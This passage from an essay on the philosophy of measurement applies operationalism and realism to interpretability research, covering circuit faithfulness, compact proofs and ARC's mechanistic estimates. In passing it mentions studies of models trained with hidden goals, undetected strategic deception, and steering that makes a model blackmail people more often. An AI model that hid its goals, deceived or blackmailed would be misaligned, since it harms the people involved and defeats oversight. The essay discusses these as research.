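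The programme shares something with Bridgman's treatment of theoretical concepts. From early on, he accepted some that nobody could measure directly, provided the theory was connected to operations somewhere. He was more suspicious of concepts, such as the electric field, that could be detected only through the quantities that defined them. Google DeepMind similarly prefers validation that isn't stated purely in interpretability terms. It gives little weight to the claim that an SAE feature has causal effects and seems, from the texts that activate it, to represent awareness of evaluation. It gives more weight to the finding that steering with a vector built from evaluation-related prompts makes a model blackmail people more often. That experiment could have had a different result whatever researchers called the vector.

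### When two procedures disagree

Circuits are a good test of what strict operationalism implies when two ways of measuring the same thing give different answers. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that faithfulness scores were highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes in how researchers ablate the network outside the circuit. They concluded that the scores reflect researchers' choices as well as the circuit's components, and that the ablation partly determines the task a circuit has to perform.

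A toy example shows how that can happen. Suppose that a model's margin between the right and wrong names is

margin = g × n

where g comes from a component that signals that a name should come next, and n comes from a component that tracks which name the sentence repeats. On every prompt in the test set, g is 2 and n is 1.5, so the full model's margin is 3. A researcher proposes a circuit that contains only the second component. If she ablates the first by setting it to its average, g stays at 2, the margin stays at 3, and her circuit is perfectly faithful. If she sets it to zero, the margin is zero and so is the circuit's faithfulness.

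Wang and colleagues used averages that similarly preserved the sentence's grammar, so their circuit didn't have to compute the grammar.

A strict operationalist would say that the two ablations define two concepts, both called "faithfulness", and that neither score is wrong. A realist can also accept both scores in the toy example, because they measure different real properties of the network. Averaging tests whether the circuit carries the information that distinguishes one prompt from another, and zeroing tests whether it can produce the behaviour unaided. The realist has to say that at least one score is wrong only when someone offers both as measurements of one attribute, such as how much of the mechanism the circuit contains.

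Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, builds this dependence into the definition of the score. One experiment compares a small network that classifies handwritten digits with a simplified version that merges the 512 units in its second hidden layer into 256. Asiaee runs both networks on two images, copies some of the internal values from one image's run into the other's, and checks whether the networks still give the same answer. They agree 98.4 per cent of the time when each value has a 10 per cent chance of being copied, but only 55.9 per cent of the time when the chance is 50 per cent.

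The swap rate can also affect comparisons between methods. With 128 units left, merging units gave a fidelity of 0.956 at the lower rate, compared with 0.917 for deleting the units whose activations varied least. At the higher rate, merging gave 0.483 and deleting gave 0.493, a difference well within the margin of error.

Asiaee holds that changing the swap rate changes the claim under test, so researchers should state which inputs and interventions they average over. This is close to operationalism about fidelity, and it seems right, because once a researcher has specified the inputs, the interventions and how to compare outputs, it is hard to see what else "fidelity" would mean. But Asiaee does not extend this to understanding, and warns that the procedure can't guarantee that a chosen metric captures "mechanistic truth".

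The problem is harder for methods that search for circuits. For the pronoun behaviour in GPT-2 Small, EAP-IG and Khadka's agent found circuits of very different sizes that met the same standard of faithfulness. If "the pronoun circuit" means whatever a search method returns, there are two pronoun circuits, and the results don't conflict. If it means the structure that produces the behaviour, at least one of the two is missing edges or includes unnecessary ones, unless the network has more than one route to the answer. Researchers who try to improve search methods usually use the second meaning, since they count edges that do nothing for the behaviour as mistakes.

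### Objections and replies

The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that Bridgman's rule would multiply concepts endlessly and defeat the scientific aim of a simple, unified account of the world. For example, Asiaee combined four swap rates with three ways of comparing outputs in one analysis. Under a strict reading of Bridgman's rule, these twelve combinations define twelve different concepts of fidelity for a single simplified network.

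Bridgman would reply that researchers should treat different operations as different concepts until they have shown that the operations measure the same thing. Asiaee's results show how this could work. At swap rates of up to 20 per cent, all three ways of comparing outputs gave fidelities between 0.94 and 0.99, with overlapping margins of error, so little is lost by using one name for them. At 50 per cent, counting disagreements gave 0.674 and a measure based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence gave 0.578, and the margins no longer overlapped. A researcher who had assumed a single concept from the start might not have looked for the point at which the measures began to differ.

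The opposite problem, using one term for many different definitions, may do more damage in practice. *Psychology's Questionable Research Fundamentals (QRFs)* describes how operationalist practice led to this in psychology. Two interpretability papers can likewise both report "faithfulness" but measure different things, even though a consistent operationalist would give the two measures different names.

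Donald Gillies raised a more serious difficulty, that a test can never be mistaken if it defines its own target. *Method Effects and the Meaning of Measurement* says that the results then count as measurements "simply by fiat". A strict operationalist can still allow for luck by defining reading ability as the average score a child would get over many repetitions of the test. But in the earlier reading example, some children had a stable advantage from following football, so on her definition that advantage is part of their reading ability. She can report the test's reliability, but she can't call the influence of football a fault in the test.

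The same thing would happen with circuits. Asiaee ran GPT-2 Small on altered prompts, restored some heads to the values they had on the original prompts, and measured how much of the margin between the names this recovered. Restoring three name-mover heads recovered 96.4 per cent, and restoring thirteen heads recovered 97.2 per cent. If this score defined understanding, someone who knew about only the three name movers would understand the behaviour almost as well as someone who knew about all thirteen heads, though the first person might have no idea how the model detects the repeated name. Three heads are probably enough because their restored values already contain what the earlier heads computed.

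The weaker versions of operationalism avoid this. If a test gives only part of a concept's meaning, researchers can check it against the other parts, for example by asking the person how the model detects the repetition. The psychologist Donald Campbell wanted several operations for a related reason. *William Wimsatt, Donald Campbell, and the Idea of Robustness* explains that Campbell took operations to be signs of something real, which might have attributes that no single operation could detect. This is already a realist position, though a looser one than Denny Borsboom and colleagues' account of validity, which *Primacy of theory?* describes.

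If no test can be mistaken, it is also hard to see how anyone could improve one. Chang describes how Josiah Wedgwood, the eighteenth-century potter, measured the temperature of kilns that were too hot for mercury thermometers. He measured how much pieces of clay shrank in them and assumed that the shrinkage was proportional to the temperature above red heat. When he converted his scale to Fahrenheit, his air furnace came out at 21,877 degrees. On the strict view, this number was correct by definition, and anyone with a different thermometer was measuring something else.

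The chemist John Frederic Daniell disagreed. Chemists knew that silver melts very soon after it turns bright red, without much more fuel or draught, but Wedgwood's scale put its melting point at four and a half times the temperature of red heat. Daniell could criticise the scale without a perfect thermometer because people already knew a good deal about heating things. In Chang's view, operations such as heating, though not themselves measurements, carry enough of a concept's meaning to show that a measurement has gone wrong.

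Interpretability researchers can sometimes argue in the same way. The naive circuit scored higher on faithfulness, but Wang and colleagues did not accept it as the better explanation because it failed their test of completeness. Adding that test was an improvement, judged by what people want from an explanation of a mechanism. But it is doubtful that "mechanistic understanding" has as many settled uses as "temperature" had in Daniell's day. If it has fewer, researchers have less to check a new test against.

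People may still optimise for a task until success on it no longer indicates what they hoped it would, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Google DeepMind illustrates it with a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now". Such a detector could score very well on a benchmark and miss strategic deception entirely. A strict operationalist who had defined lie detection by that benchmark would have no grounds for calling the detector a failure.

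The danger also affects tasks designed to test understanding. In one study, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers who didn't know the goal tried to discover it. Google DeepMind recommends this as a task that is about understanding a model. It also notes that a small fraction of the documents in the second group's dataset were obviously suspicious, so some solutions amounted to a sophisticated search through text. A team could improve at such searches without learning anything about the network's internals.

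An operationalist who treats the task as a working definition can drop it when it no longer serves its purpose. For Nanda's team, that purpose is the North Star, which concerns how future AI systems will behave. The team can therefore discover that a proxy has failed without deciding what understanding is. This is enough for choosing between tools, but not for claiming that a team's scores have risen faster than its understanding, because that claim requires "understanding" to mean something besides the scores.

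## Two definitions that turn understanding into a number

Proxy tasks like Google DeepMind's give evidence of understanding but don't measure how much there is. Two other proposals quantify it. One scores an explanation of a network by the mathematical proof it makes possible, and the other by how well it lets an algorithm estimate the network's performance without sampling examples. Both assume that if you understand why a network performs well, working out how well it performs takes less effort than checking every case.

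### Proofs about small transformers

For *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random seed, to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each model has one layer with a single attention head, and on average the models answer 99.92 per cent of all possible inputs correctly. The head attends about 3.4 times as much to a number as to the next smaller one, almost regardless of the order of the numbers, and copies whatever it attends to into the output.

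The team then used this knowledge to prove theorems of the form

average accuracy over all inputs ≥ b

Each proof combines an argument that holds for any model of this design with a calculation on one model's weights that produces the bound b. The calculation is by far the longer part, so the number of arithmetic operations in it serves as the length of the proof. The tightness of the bound is b divided by the model's true accuracy. Proofs range from a null proof, which requires no computation and shows only that accuracy is at least zero, to a brute-force proof, which runs the model on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs and gets the exact accuracy.

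Proofs between these extremes have to account for the parts of the model that the explanation leaves out. Wang and colleagues replaced such parts with averages, but a proof has to assume that they take whatever values would most reduce the model's performance. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation. It avoids the arbitrary choice of ablation that made faithfulness scores so unstable in Miller and colleagues' work, but it can make the bound far too pessimistic.

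The cubic proof uses part of the mechanism. It establishes that the model is right about an input by checking only simpler sequences with the same largest number, the same last number and at most one other value from that input. The number of cases therefore grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power.

Sub-cubic proofs avoid even these combinations of three numbers. They find the worst case for separate parts of the model and add the results, although there may be no real input that produces all these worst cases at once. Suppose two parts of a margin depend on the same number. When it is small they contribute 0 and 10, and when it is large they contribute 10 and 0. The true margin is always 10, but the separate minima add up to 0. One remedy, which Gross and colleagues call the "mean+diff trick", is to move the second part's average at each value of the shared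 number into the first part before taking the minima. This gives 10 in the example, and it raised their average bound from 0.349 to 0.702.

They also wanted to quantify how much understanding each proof used. Their measure, unexplained dimensionality, is the number of free parameters still needed to describe the model's behaviour if the proof's assumptions about the model's structure are correct. The brute-force proof assumes nothing, so it needs 64 output scores for each of the 64⁴ inputs, or 64⁵ (2³⁰) numbers in total. The cubic proof breaks the model into five tables. Three have 64 × 64 entries and two have 64 × 4, for a total of 12,800, or roughly 2¹⁴.

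Of the 102 proof strategies, 100 were sub-cubic. Five of the 102 appear below, with operations and dimensions rounded to the nearest power of two:

| Proof | Average bound | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 0.9992 | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 0.9531 | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 0.702 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic without the mean+diff trick | 0.349 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic with simplified attention scores | 0.675 | 2²² | 2¹² |

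The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force and loses less than five percentage points. The sub-cubic proof is 16 times shorter than the cubic proof but loses another 25 points.

### Why the indicators move apart

The number of unexplained dimensions falls from the brute-force proof to the sub-cubic proof, but the bound loosens. If fewer unexplained dimensions and a tighter bound both reflected one underlying attribute, as scores on two reading tests reflect reading ability, we would expect them to improve together.

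Gross and colleagues call this a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups reverses when the groups are pooled. Within a class of proofs, more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. For example, some sub-cubic proofs assume that the attention scores depend on a single pattern, the size of the number attended to. Models that fit this assumption more closely had tighter bounds, and in one kind of proof the closeness of fit accounted for 41 per cent of the variation in tightness. Across all the proofs, however, more understanding went with looser bounds. They argue that this happens because understanding compresses a model, and compression usually loses something.

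I'd read less into the pooled trend than the comparison with reading tests suggests.

The same team devised every proof with the same knowledge of the models, so the differences between proofs don't reflect how much anyone understood. A better test would hold proof length fixed and vary the explanation. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) cites one such result, in which a more detailed explanation of networks trained on group operations (a generalisation of arithmetic) gave a tighter bound with a proof of the same length.

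Unexplained dimensionality makes sense only alongside the bound, because it is calculated as if the proof's assumptions were true. A false assumption lowers the count as much as a true one, and the difference shows only in the bound. The null proof should score zero, since it leaves nothing to compute, yet it requires no understanding. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats the tightness of a bound as the accuracy of an explanation and the compactness of the proof as the explanation's simplicity, and notes that accuracy and simplicity are in tension.

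### Larger networks and growing errors

The cubic proof scales well to longer inputs. For models that pick the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, but Gross and colleagues used the cubic proof to obtain an average bound of 88.4 per cent in under two minutes. More complicated networks are harder to analyse this way. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extended the approach to the multi-layer perceptron in networks that add numbers as on a clock face, which earlier explanations had left as a black box.

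People had to write these proofs by hand for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* outlines how to construct them from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that reconstructs the activations of several layers from one set of features. For a full language model, the resulting bounds are vacuous, meaning that they guarantee nothing useful, although they are informative within a single multi-layer perceptron. Errors grow from layer to layer according to

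error bound at this layer = K × (error bound at the previous layer) + new error

where K limits how much the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K is 2 and every layer adds an error of 0.1, the bound after ten layers is 102.3, even if the actual errors mostly cancel out.

Gross and colleagues regard poor bounds as signs of gaps in understanding. That seems right when finding a missing piece of the mechanism would tighten the bound. But they also suspect that there is often no short, human-readable reason why small errors don't build up. If so, a team could know everything about a network that a person can usefully know and still prove only a very weak bound. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of typical behavior.

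### Explanations as estimates

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded that work, has developed this alternative. *AlgZoo*, ARC's January 2026 post about a collection of tiny trained networks, treats an explanation of a network as a "mechanistic estimate" of its loss, the quantity that training reduces. In the examples, ARC instead estimates accuracy, which is closely related.

A mechanistic estimator deduces a network's performance from its structure, whereas sampling generalises from examples. ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the difference with a network whose inputs are strings of n bits. A crude argument suggests that the network's average output is 0, but the output is 1 on all hundred inputs checked. Sampling therefore estimates the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator returns 100/2ⁿ, because it counts the hundred known outputs and keeps the estimate of 0 for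 the rest unless it has found something in the network's structure that connects them. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic" and relies on its researchers' judgement.

One way to score an estimate is to compare its error with that of sampling, given the same amount of computation. For a network with an accuracy of 95.3 per cent, each sampled answer has a variance of 0.953 × 0.047, or about 0.045, so 10,000 samples give a typical error of about 0.2 percentage points. To match sampling, a mechanistic estimate has to be at least that accurate, on average over similar networks, using the same amount of computation as 10,000 runs.

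ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that this is always possible with the right explanation. In its simplest form, there is an estimator for each type of network that, given a suitable explanation, satisfies

(estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × variance of the network's output

in roughly the time that 1/ε² runs of the network would take. The explanation may be no longer than a fixed multiple of the network's own description. As ARC points out, this version has a loophole, because the explanation could simply state the true average. The revised version therefore asks the estimator many randomly chosen questions about the network and averages the errors. A tester would deal with a student who had memorised a paper in much the same way.

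Knowing a network's structure can save a lot of computation. Suppose a network does something catastrophic only when three conditions hold, each with a one-in-a-million probability. Someone who knows that the conditions are independent can estimate each probability separately and multiply them to get 10⁻¹⁸, using about three million samples instead of the roughly 10¹⁸ that direct sampling would need.

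ARC's other score, surprise accounting, is in bits, where one bit is the surprise of a fair coin landing on a particular side:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

An explanation gains surprise whenever it relies on a check whose result would have been unlikely by chance. ARC counts a network as fully understood when its explanation's total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network, which is roughly how much training narrowed down the possibilities.

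### Forty bits for ten parameters

ARC's smallest worked example is a network with two hidden neurons and ten parameters. It takes two numbers, x₀ and x₁, one after the other, and must output the position of the second-largest, which in this case is the smaller. It gets about one in 13,000 inputs wrong.

ARC first rescales the neurons so that the input weights are +1 and −1, which leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. The neurons set negative values to zero and add no constants, so the plane of possible inputs divides into wedges that meet at the origin. Within each wedge, the score for the second position minus the score for the first is

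Δ = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

with both coefficients positive. The network is right if Δ is positive when x₀ is larger and negative when x₁ is larger. Three groups of checks establish that it nearly always is:

- The signs of all ten parameters, and whether each of the four hidden-to-hidden weights is larger or smaller than 1 in size, cost 14 bits.
- In four wedges, it is enough to know which coefficient is larger, which costs 4 bits.
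- In the two wedges that contain the line x₀ = x₁, the coefficients have to be almost equal. They agree to within 1 part in 2¹¹, which costs 11 bits for each wedge, or 22 in all.

Rescaling the neurons and deducing the form of Δ cost nothing, because neither step depends on a surprising fact about the weights. The explanation therefore costs

14 + 4 + 22 = 40 bits

Almost no surprise remains after that. The slight mismatch between the coefficients tilts the network's decision boundary away from the line x₀ = x₁. The two wedges between the boundary and the line together span about 1/2¹¹ of a radian out of a full circle of 2π, so the predicted error rate is 1 in 2π × 2¹¹, or about 1 in 13,000. This is very close to the measured rate. Sampling would need tens of thousands of inputs to reach the same precision.

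Less careful checking would not have reduced the total number of bits much. If ARC had compared the coefficients only to within 1 part in 2⁵, that step would have taken 10 bits instead of 22, but the network's near-perfect accuracy would then have added roughly 12 bits of surprise.

ARC says that 40 bits "plausibly matches" the optimisation that went into the network, and is fairly comfortable claiming a full understanding. This comparison is the weakest step because ARC counted the bits in the explanation but did not separately measure the bits of optimisation. It argues that training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal.

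### Partial success with 432 parameters

ARC's network that reads three numbers has 32 parameters and is 98.5 per cent accurate. ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases, roughly matched sampling, and thinks it more or less fully understands the result. The next network that ARC studied in detail reads ten numbers, has 16 hidden neurons and 432 parameters, and is 95.3 per cent accurate. Checking every case is no longer practical because the number of cases grows exponentially with the length of the computation.

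ARC instead worked out what five of the neurons do. Neuron 2 approximately stores the largest number before the latest one, or zero if all the earlier numbers were negative. Neuron 4 stores how far the latest number exceeds that maximum. Neuron 7 stores the maximum so far minus the latest number. Neurons 6 and 1 store the same difference, except that each leaves one earlier number out of the maximum.

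These "leave-one-out" maxima are useful because if removing a number lowers the maximum, that number was the largest, and the new maximum is the second-largest. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima with 22 hidden neurons. It is 99 per cent accurate, which is better than the trained network.

ARC still could not produce an estimate of the trained network's accuracy that competed with sampling. Most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections that are hard to separate. ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to neurons in the handmade network. It also did not account for its approximation errors, which matter more for the more complex neurons. ARC concludes that its explanation is incomplete.

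That conclusion is fair, since knowing a good algorithm for a task is different from knowing which algorithm a particular network uses. But the findings about the five neurons are about the trained network, and on Khalifa's account someone who knew them would understand it a little. Matching sampling is a pass-or-fail test, so it gives no credit for partial understanding. Surprise accounting could in principle credit a partial explanation for each bit of surprise it removes, but ARC gives no total for this network.

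### Whether anyone has met the challenge

ARC challenged other researchers to find a mechanistic method that matches sampling on the 432-parameter network. To rule out lucky guesses, it suggested averaging the error over versions of the network with noise added to the weights. Nobody appears to have published a solution as of early October 2026. When ARC later announced the White-Box Estimation Challenge, it still described mechanistic estimates for trained networks as "challenging, even for tiny models".

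Researchers have made more progress on networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) track the means, covariances and higher-order statistics of the activations from layer to layer. On random networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, their method outperformed sampling, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. They also proved that, for a fixed depth and a small enough target error, one version is faster than sampling by a factor equal to the network's width. But these networks have not learned anything, so the work shows that estimation without sampling can succeed without showing that anyone can explain a trained mechanism. According to ARC, the methods also break down as networks get deeper.

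The contest therefore uses random networks. They are 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, and entries are open until 17 October 2026, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. The earlier phase used narrower, deeper networks. In *predicting a network without running*, jamesrahenry, a participant in that phase, says that purely analytic methods lost to careful sampling. One entrant also found and reported a bug in the operation counter that roughly doubled the available budget. The rules allow sampling, so a low error is not by itself evidence of a mechanistic explanation.

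### What kind of number results

The psychologist Joel Michell has argued since the 1990s that other psychologists often measure attributes without testing whether they are quantitative. An attribute is quantitative only if its levels are ordered and the differences between them add up, as lengths do. That an attribute has this structure is an empirical hypothesis that may be false. Stevens's definition of measurement required only assigning numbers by a rule, which does not test this hypothesis. The Mohs scale, for example, ranks minerals by which can scratch which, so diamond's score of 10 and fluorite's score of 4 do not mean that diamond is two and a half times as hard.

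Operations and bits are each on a ratio scale, with a true zero and equal units, so a proof of 2²⁵ operations is 16 times as long as one of 2²¹. But these scales measure computational work and improbability, and nobody has shown that removing 20 bits of surprise always adds the same amount of understanding. Michell wants this kind of hypothesis tested. Even the ratios between proof lengths are not entirely fixed, because length depends on the system in which the proof is written, as Gross and colleagues note.

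Compact proofs yield only a partial order, meaning that some pairs of proofs can't be ranked. One proof clearly beats another if it has a tighter bound without being longer. For example, the mean+diff trick doubles the bound at about the same proof length. The brute-force, cubic and sub-cubic proofs can't be ranked because each is shorter than the one before but has a looser bound. Counting unexplained dimensions makes ranking harder still, because the proof with simplified attention scores leaves fewer of them than the standard sub-cubic proof but is slightly longer and has a slightly looser bound. An engineer could decide how much extra length a tighter bound justifies, but her decision would depend on her needs. If she required a guarantee of 95 per cent, the average sub-cubic bound would be useless to her however short the proof.

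Any two estimators can be ranked by their error on a given set of networks at a fixed compute budget, but the ranking can change with the budget or the networks. In jamesrahenry's informal tests, analytic formulas beat sampling up to about 24 layers in networks 64 neurons wide, and still beat it past 48 layers in networks 1,024 neurons wide.

Surprise accounting comes closest to a single scale. Once people agree on how to count surprise, they can rank all explanations of one network by their total bits. Comparing networks is harder because it depends on the unmeasured bits of optimisation. The definition also leaves open whether an excess of ten bits means the same for a network with ten parameters as for one with ten billion.

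### Understanding without a human

Neither score requires human understanding, because a computer can check a long proof or run an estimator without anyone following the reasoning. Gross and colleagues interpreted their models before writing the proofs, so their bounds partly reflect human understanding. Bounds from proofs generated automatically from crosscoders would reflect it less.

ARC expects networks to contain structures too complex for people to understand fully. It wants explanations written in a formal language, and these explanations may be as large and incomprehensible as the networks themselves. An algorithm, rather than a person, would use them to produce the estimates. ARC calls its goal "full, algorithmic understanding", in contrast to the partial, human understanding that most interpretability research seeks. It describes its approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but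 perhaps not as "interpretability".

This is a reasonable goal for someone who needs to know how likely a model is to do something catastrophic, since a reliable estimate is useful whether or not anyone can follow its derivation. But, like the unreadable ten-million-line derivation, such an estimate would not give anyone understanding as Khalifa, Strevens or de Regt describe it. ARC's scores apply to an explanation and the algorithm that uses it, so measuring how well ARC's researchers understand the 432-parameter network would take a separate test, such as asking them to predict which inputs the network will get wrong if neuron 4 is ablated.

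## Realism: understanding as an attribute that causes test scores

If ARC's researchers tried to predict which inputs the 432-parameter network gets wrong without neuron 4, each would get a score. A realist would ask what caused the differences between those scores. The psychometrician Denny Borsboom and two colleagues at the University of Amsterdam developed the best-known form of realism about measurement.

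### What the causal account requires

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, in *The concept of validity* (2004), call a test valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variation in the test's outcomes. On this account, a test's validity doesn't depend on whether anyone has evidence for it or trusts the test. Hood (2009), in *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism*, contrasts this account with that of the psychologist Samuel Messick, for whom validity is a property of the inferences people draw from scores.

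Borsboom had made an earlier version of the argument in his doctoral thesis, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, where he concluded that validity does not come in degrees and that unreliability and bias have no direct bearing on it. He distinguished whether a test measures the right attribute from how well it measures it. The reading test whose passages were all about football is valid on this account, because reading ability affects the scores, and it would still be valid if reading ability accounted for 5 per cent of their variance instead of 64.

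The causal account sets a rather weak requirement for validity. Searching a model for a hidden goal would be a valid test of mechanistic understanding if understanding made any difference to success, even if skill at searching through text made a much larger difference. Someone deciding whether to trust the scores also needs to know the loading, or how strongly understanding affects them, and the causal account leaves that to statisticians.

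### Why latent variable models presuppose realism

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003) that psychometricians are inconsistent if they use latent variable models without believing that the variables exist.

The realist case against operationalism also applies to interpretability. A test might have three tasks: predicting the effect of an ablation, locating a mechanism and repairing a fault. If a latent variable is only a weighted sum of scores, then the scores for prediction and location define one variable, and the scores for location and repair define another. An operationalist therefore can't formulate the hypothesis that all three tasks measure the same thing.

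The direction of the relationship between a construct and its indicators also matters. In a reflective model, the construct causes its indicators. Dominance, for example, leads people to agree that they would make good military leaders. In a formative model, the indicators make up the construct, as income, education and neighbourhood make up socioeconomic status. A pay rise changes a person's status, not the other way round. Psychologists nearly always choose reflective models, and Borsboom and colleagues think that only realism justifies the choice. Borsboom (2006) adds that a summary score cannot cause the scores it summarises. If a leaderboard averages an interpretability tool's results on four benchmarks, the average can't explain why the tool did well on any of them.

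Users of these models also talk about error. If a test ranks John above Jane, the model gives a probability that the ranking is wrong, and the ranking can be wrong only if John and Jane have true positions on the attribute. Messick made the same point when he wrote that "one must be an ontological realist in order to be an epistemological fallibilist".

Constructivists, who regard latent variables as human inventions, might reply that a "true" model is just one that fits the data. Borsboom and colleagues answer with two models that predict exactly the same covariances, one with a single latent variable and the other with two correlated ones. If truth were only fit, both models would be equally true, and a psychologist could estimate the correlation between two traits while assuming that only one exists. They concede that a constructivist might find some other way to make sense of these procedures.

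The argument shows only what someone who uses a reflective model is committed to, and that commitment may be wrong. A good fit would not prove it right, since a latent variable model can fit even the results of coin tosses perfectly. Good fit also doesn't show whether the latent variable is a continuous trait or a set of distinct types. A model with distinct types of people produces the same means, variances and covariances as a model with continuous traits, when there is one fewer trait than there are types. Two types therefore look the same as one trait in these statistics.

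Interpretability researchers could mistake a difference between two groups for a continuous trait. In an invented example, half the people who take a test have read the paper on a circuit, and they average 8 points on each of three tasks. The others average 4, and all remaining differences are independent noise. Each group's average is 2 points from the overall mean, so the covariance between any two tasks is 2² = 4. A continuous trait with a variance of 1 and a loading of 2 on every task gives the same covariance. A tester who looked only at covariances could therefore report a single dimension of mechanistic understanding, even though the covariances came only from whether people had read the paper.

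### Differences between people and causes within a person

A causal reading of the model equates two expected scores:

E(x | f = 1) = E(x | do(f = 1))

The left side is the average score of people who happen to be at level 1 of the latent variable, and the right side is the average score of people whom an intervention has brought to that level. The two could easily differ in interpretability. People who understand a network well may also be good at statistics, so they might outscore someone who had just learned the same facts in a workshop.

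Borsboom and colleagues defend this causal reading for differences between people, but not for how one person arrives at an answer. They imagine Einstein completing the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He perceives the numbers, tries some rules, notices that each number is the sum of the previous two, and writes 13. General intelligence plays no part in this account because the concept describes how people differ.

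One round of testing also doesn't show how each individual's result comes about. If 70 per cent of researchers at some level of understanding correctly predict the effect of an ablation, each might have a 70 per cent chance of success, or seven in ten might be certain to succeed and the rest certain to fail because they have never heard of backup heads. Borsboom and colleagues cite simulations by Peter Molenaar and others in which each simulated person had a different latent structure, some with one factor and some with more. A model with one or two factors still fitted the differences between people very well. So even if a single factor fitted the differences between a hundred interpretability researchers, that would not show that any one of them has a single ability.

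The philosopher Naftali Weinberger objected that a cause in a population must be a cause in at least some of its members. If intelligence causes test scores, changing John's intelligence would have to change his score. Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, replied that a latent score is only a position relative to other people. On a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, John's score of 1 means 84 per cent of the population are below him. A tester could reduce it to 0 by lowering John's intelligence, or by leaving John alone and raising everybody else's average by one unit. Similarly, Vincenzo Nibali wore the yellow jersey because he finished first in the 2014 Tour de France, and he would have lost it with the same ride if somebody else had been faster.

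Borsboom offers this reading as logically possible but says he doesn't find it desirable or plausible. It would be odd for interpretability, because an engineer who has to certify a network needs to know what the network will do, and her understanding doesn't decrease when another team's improves.

Following a single researcher over time would provide better evidence. A tester could give her new versions of the same tasks every week while she studies a network. If her scores on prediction, location and repair improved together, as they correlate across researchers, the same dimension would describe both her progress and the differences between researchers. Borsboom and colleagues call such a construct locally homogeneous and expect few psychological constructs to qualify.

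### What could cause the scores of each bearer

For a researcher, the obvious candidate for this attribute is a mental model, her internal representation of the network's parts and how they depend on one another. The realist account fits her better than it fits Einstein and his number series, because a step-by-step account of her answer would probably mention the model. For example, to predict the effect of ablating the name-mover heads, she recalls what those heads do and that other heads can replace them, and concludes that the damage will be small.

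Experimenters could test whether a person's mental model causes their test scores by planting an error in the model. They could teach one group the published account of indirect object identification and teach another group the same account without backup heads. If the mental model does cause the scores, the second group should wrongly predict that ablating the name movers ruins the behaviour, but the groups should do equally well on questions that don't involve backup heads. This pattern of errors would be much stronger evidence than a correlation between self-rated understanding and scores.

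An automated agent's mental model would be whatever representation of the network it keeps in its activations or its notes. Testers can copy an agent, change one line of its notes and run the same test again, which they can't do with a person. Khadka's circuit-finding agent receives no description of what any head computes, so it probably has no such representation to vary. A team's score may depend on several mental models and on how well the members share them, so a higher score could come from a change in any of these.

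Written explanations are harder to fit into the realist account because they have no mental states. If an explanation has an attribute worth measuring, it is how closely the explanation corresponds to the network, which is a relation between the two. For a method such as an SAE, the attribute is a tendency to produce explanations that correspond to some class of networks.

Nibali's victory suggests that a relation can be a cause, at least if a cause is anything that would change the outcome if someone changed it. Researchers can change the correspondence between an explanation and a network by rewriting the explanation or retraining the network, and either change should affect the score. Correspondence also has an advantage over the latent scores in Borsboom's example. It does not depend on how other explanations compare, so an explanation would match its network just as well if every other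 explanation disappeared.

Whether "cause" is the right word depends on the test. When people read an explanation and then predict what the network will do, the explanation shapes their beliefs, their beliefs shape their answers, and the network determines which answers are correct. How well the explanation corresponds to the network therefore affects their scores, as do the clarity of the prose and the readers' skill. But a program that checks an explanation on a thousand inputs samples that correspondence directly. Its score estimates the explanation's accuracy on all inputs, much as a poll estimates an election result, and saying that the accuracy causes the score adds little. The tester needs to define the correspondence she is sampling.

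### Causal abstraction

The best-developed definition comes from the theory of causal abstraction, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues have applied to neural networks since 2021. A researcher writes a simple algorithm with a few variables and states which of the network's activations are supposed to hold each one. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if interventions on its variables have the same effects as the matching interventions on those activations.

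Researchers usually test this with interchange interventions, which apply patching to the network and the algorithm alike. On a base input b, they swap in values from a source input s, and then they compare the two outputs:

network(b, with activations from s) = algorithm(b, with the variable from s)

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher claims that it first sums the first two and then adds the third. The base input is 1, 2, 3 and the source input is 4, 5, 7. If the claim is right, swapping the source's partial sum of 9 into the base run should make the network answer 9 + 3 = 12. A network that adds the last two numbers first would instead have 5 + 7 = 12 swapped in and answer 1 + 12 = 13. Both networks answer every ordinary input correctly, so only the swap distinguishes them.

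Exact abstraction requires every swap to agree. In practice, researchers report the share of swaps that agree, as Asiaee did for the digit classifier. This share is defined only for a specified set of swaps.

For a realist, this definition is a large improvement on judging explanations by how convincing they seem, because two people who agree on the algorithm, the alignment and the set of swaps can still both be wrong about the result. The definition must also limit how freely researchers can translate activations into variables. A triviality result shows that without such a limit, almost any algorithm counts as an abstraction of almost any network.

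### Networks with known contents

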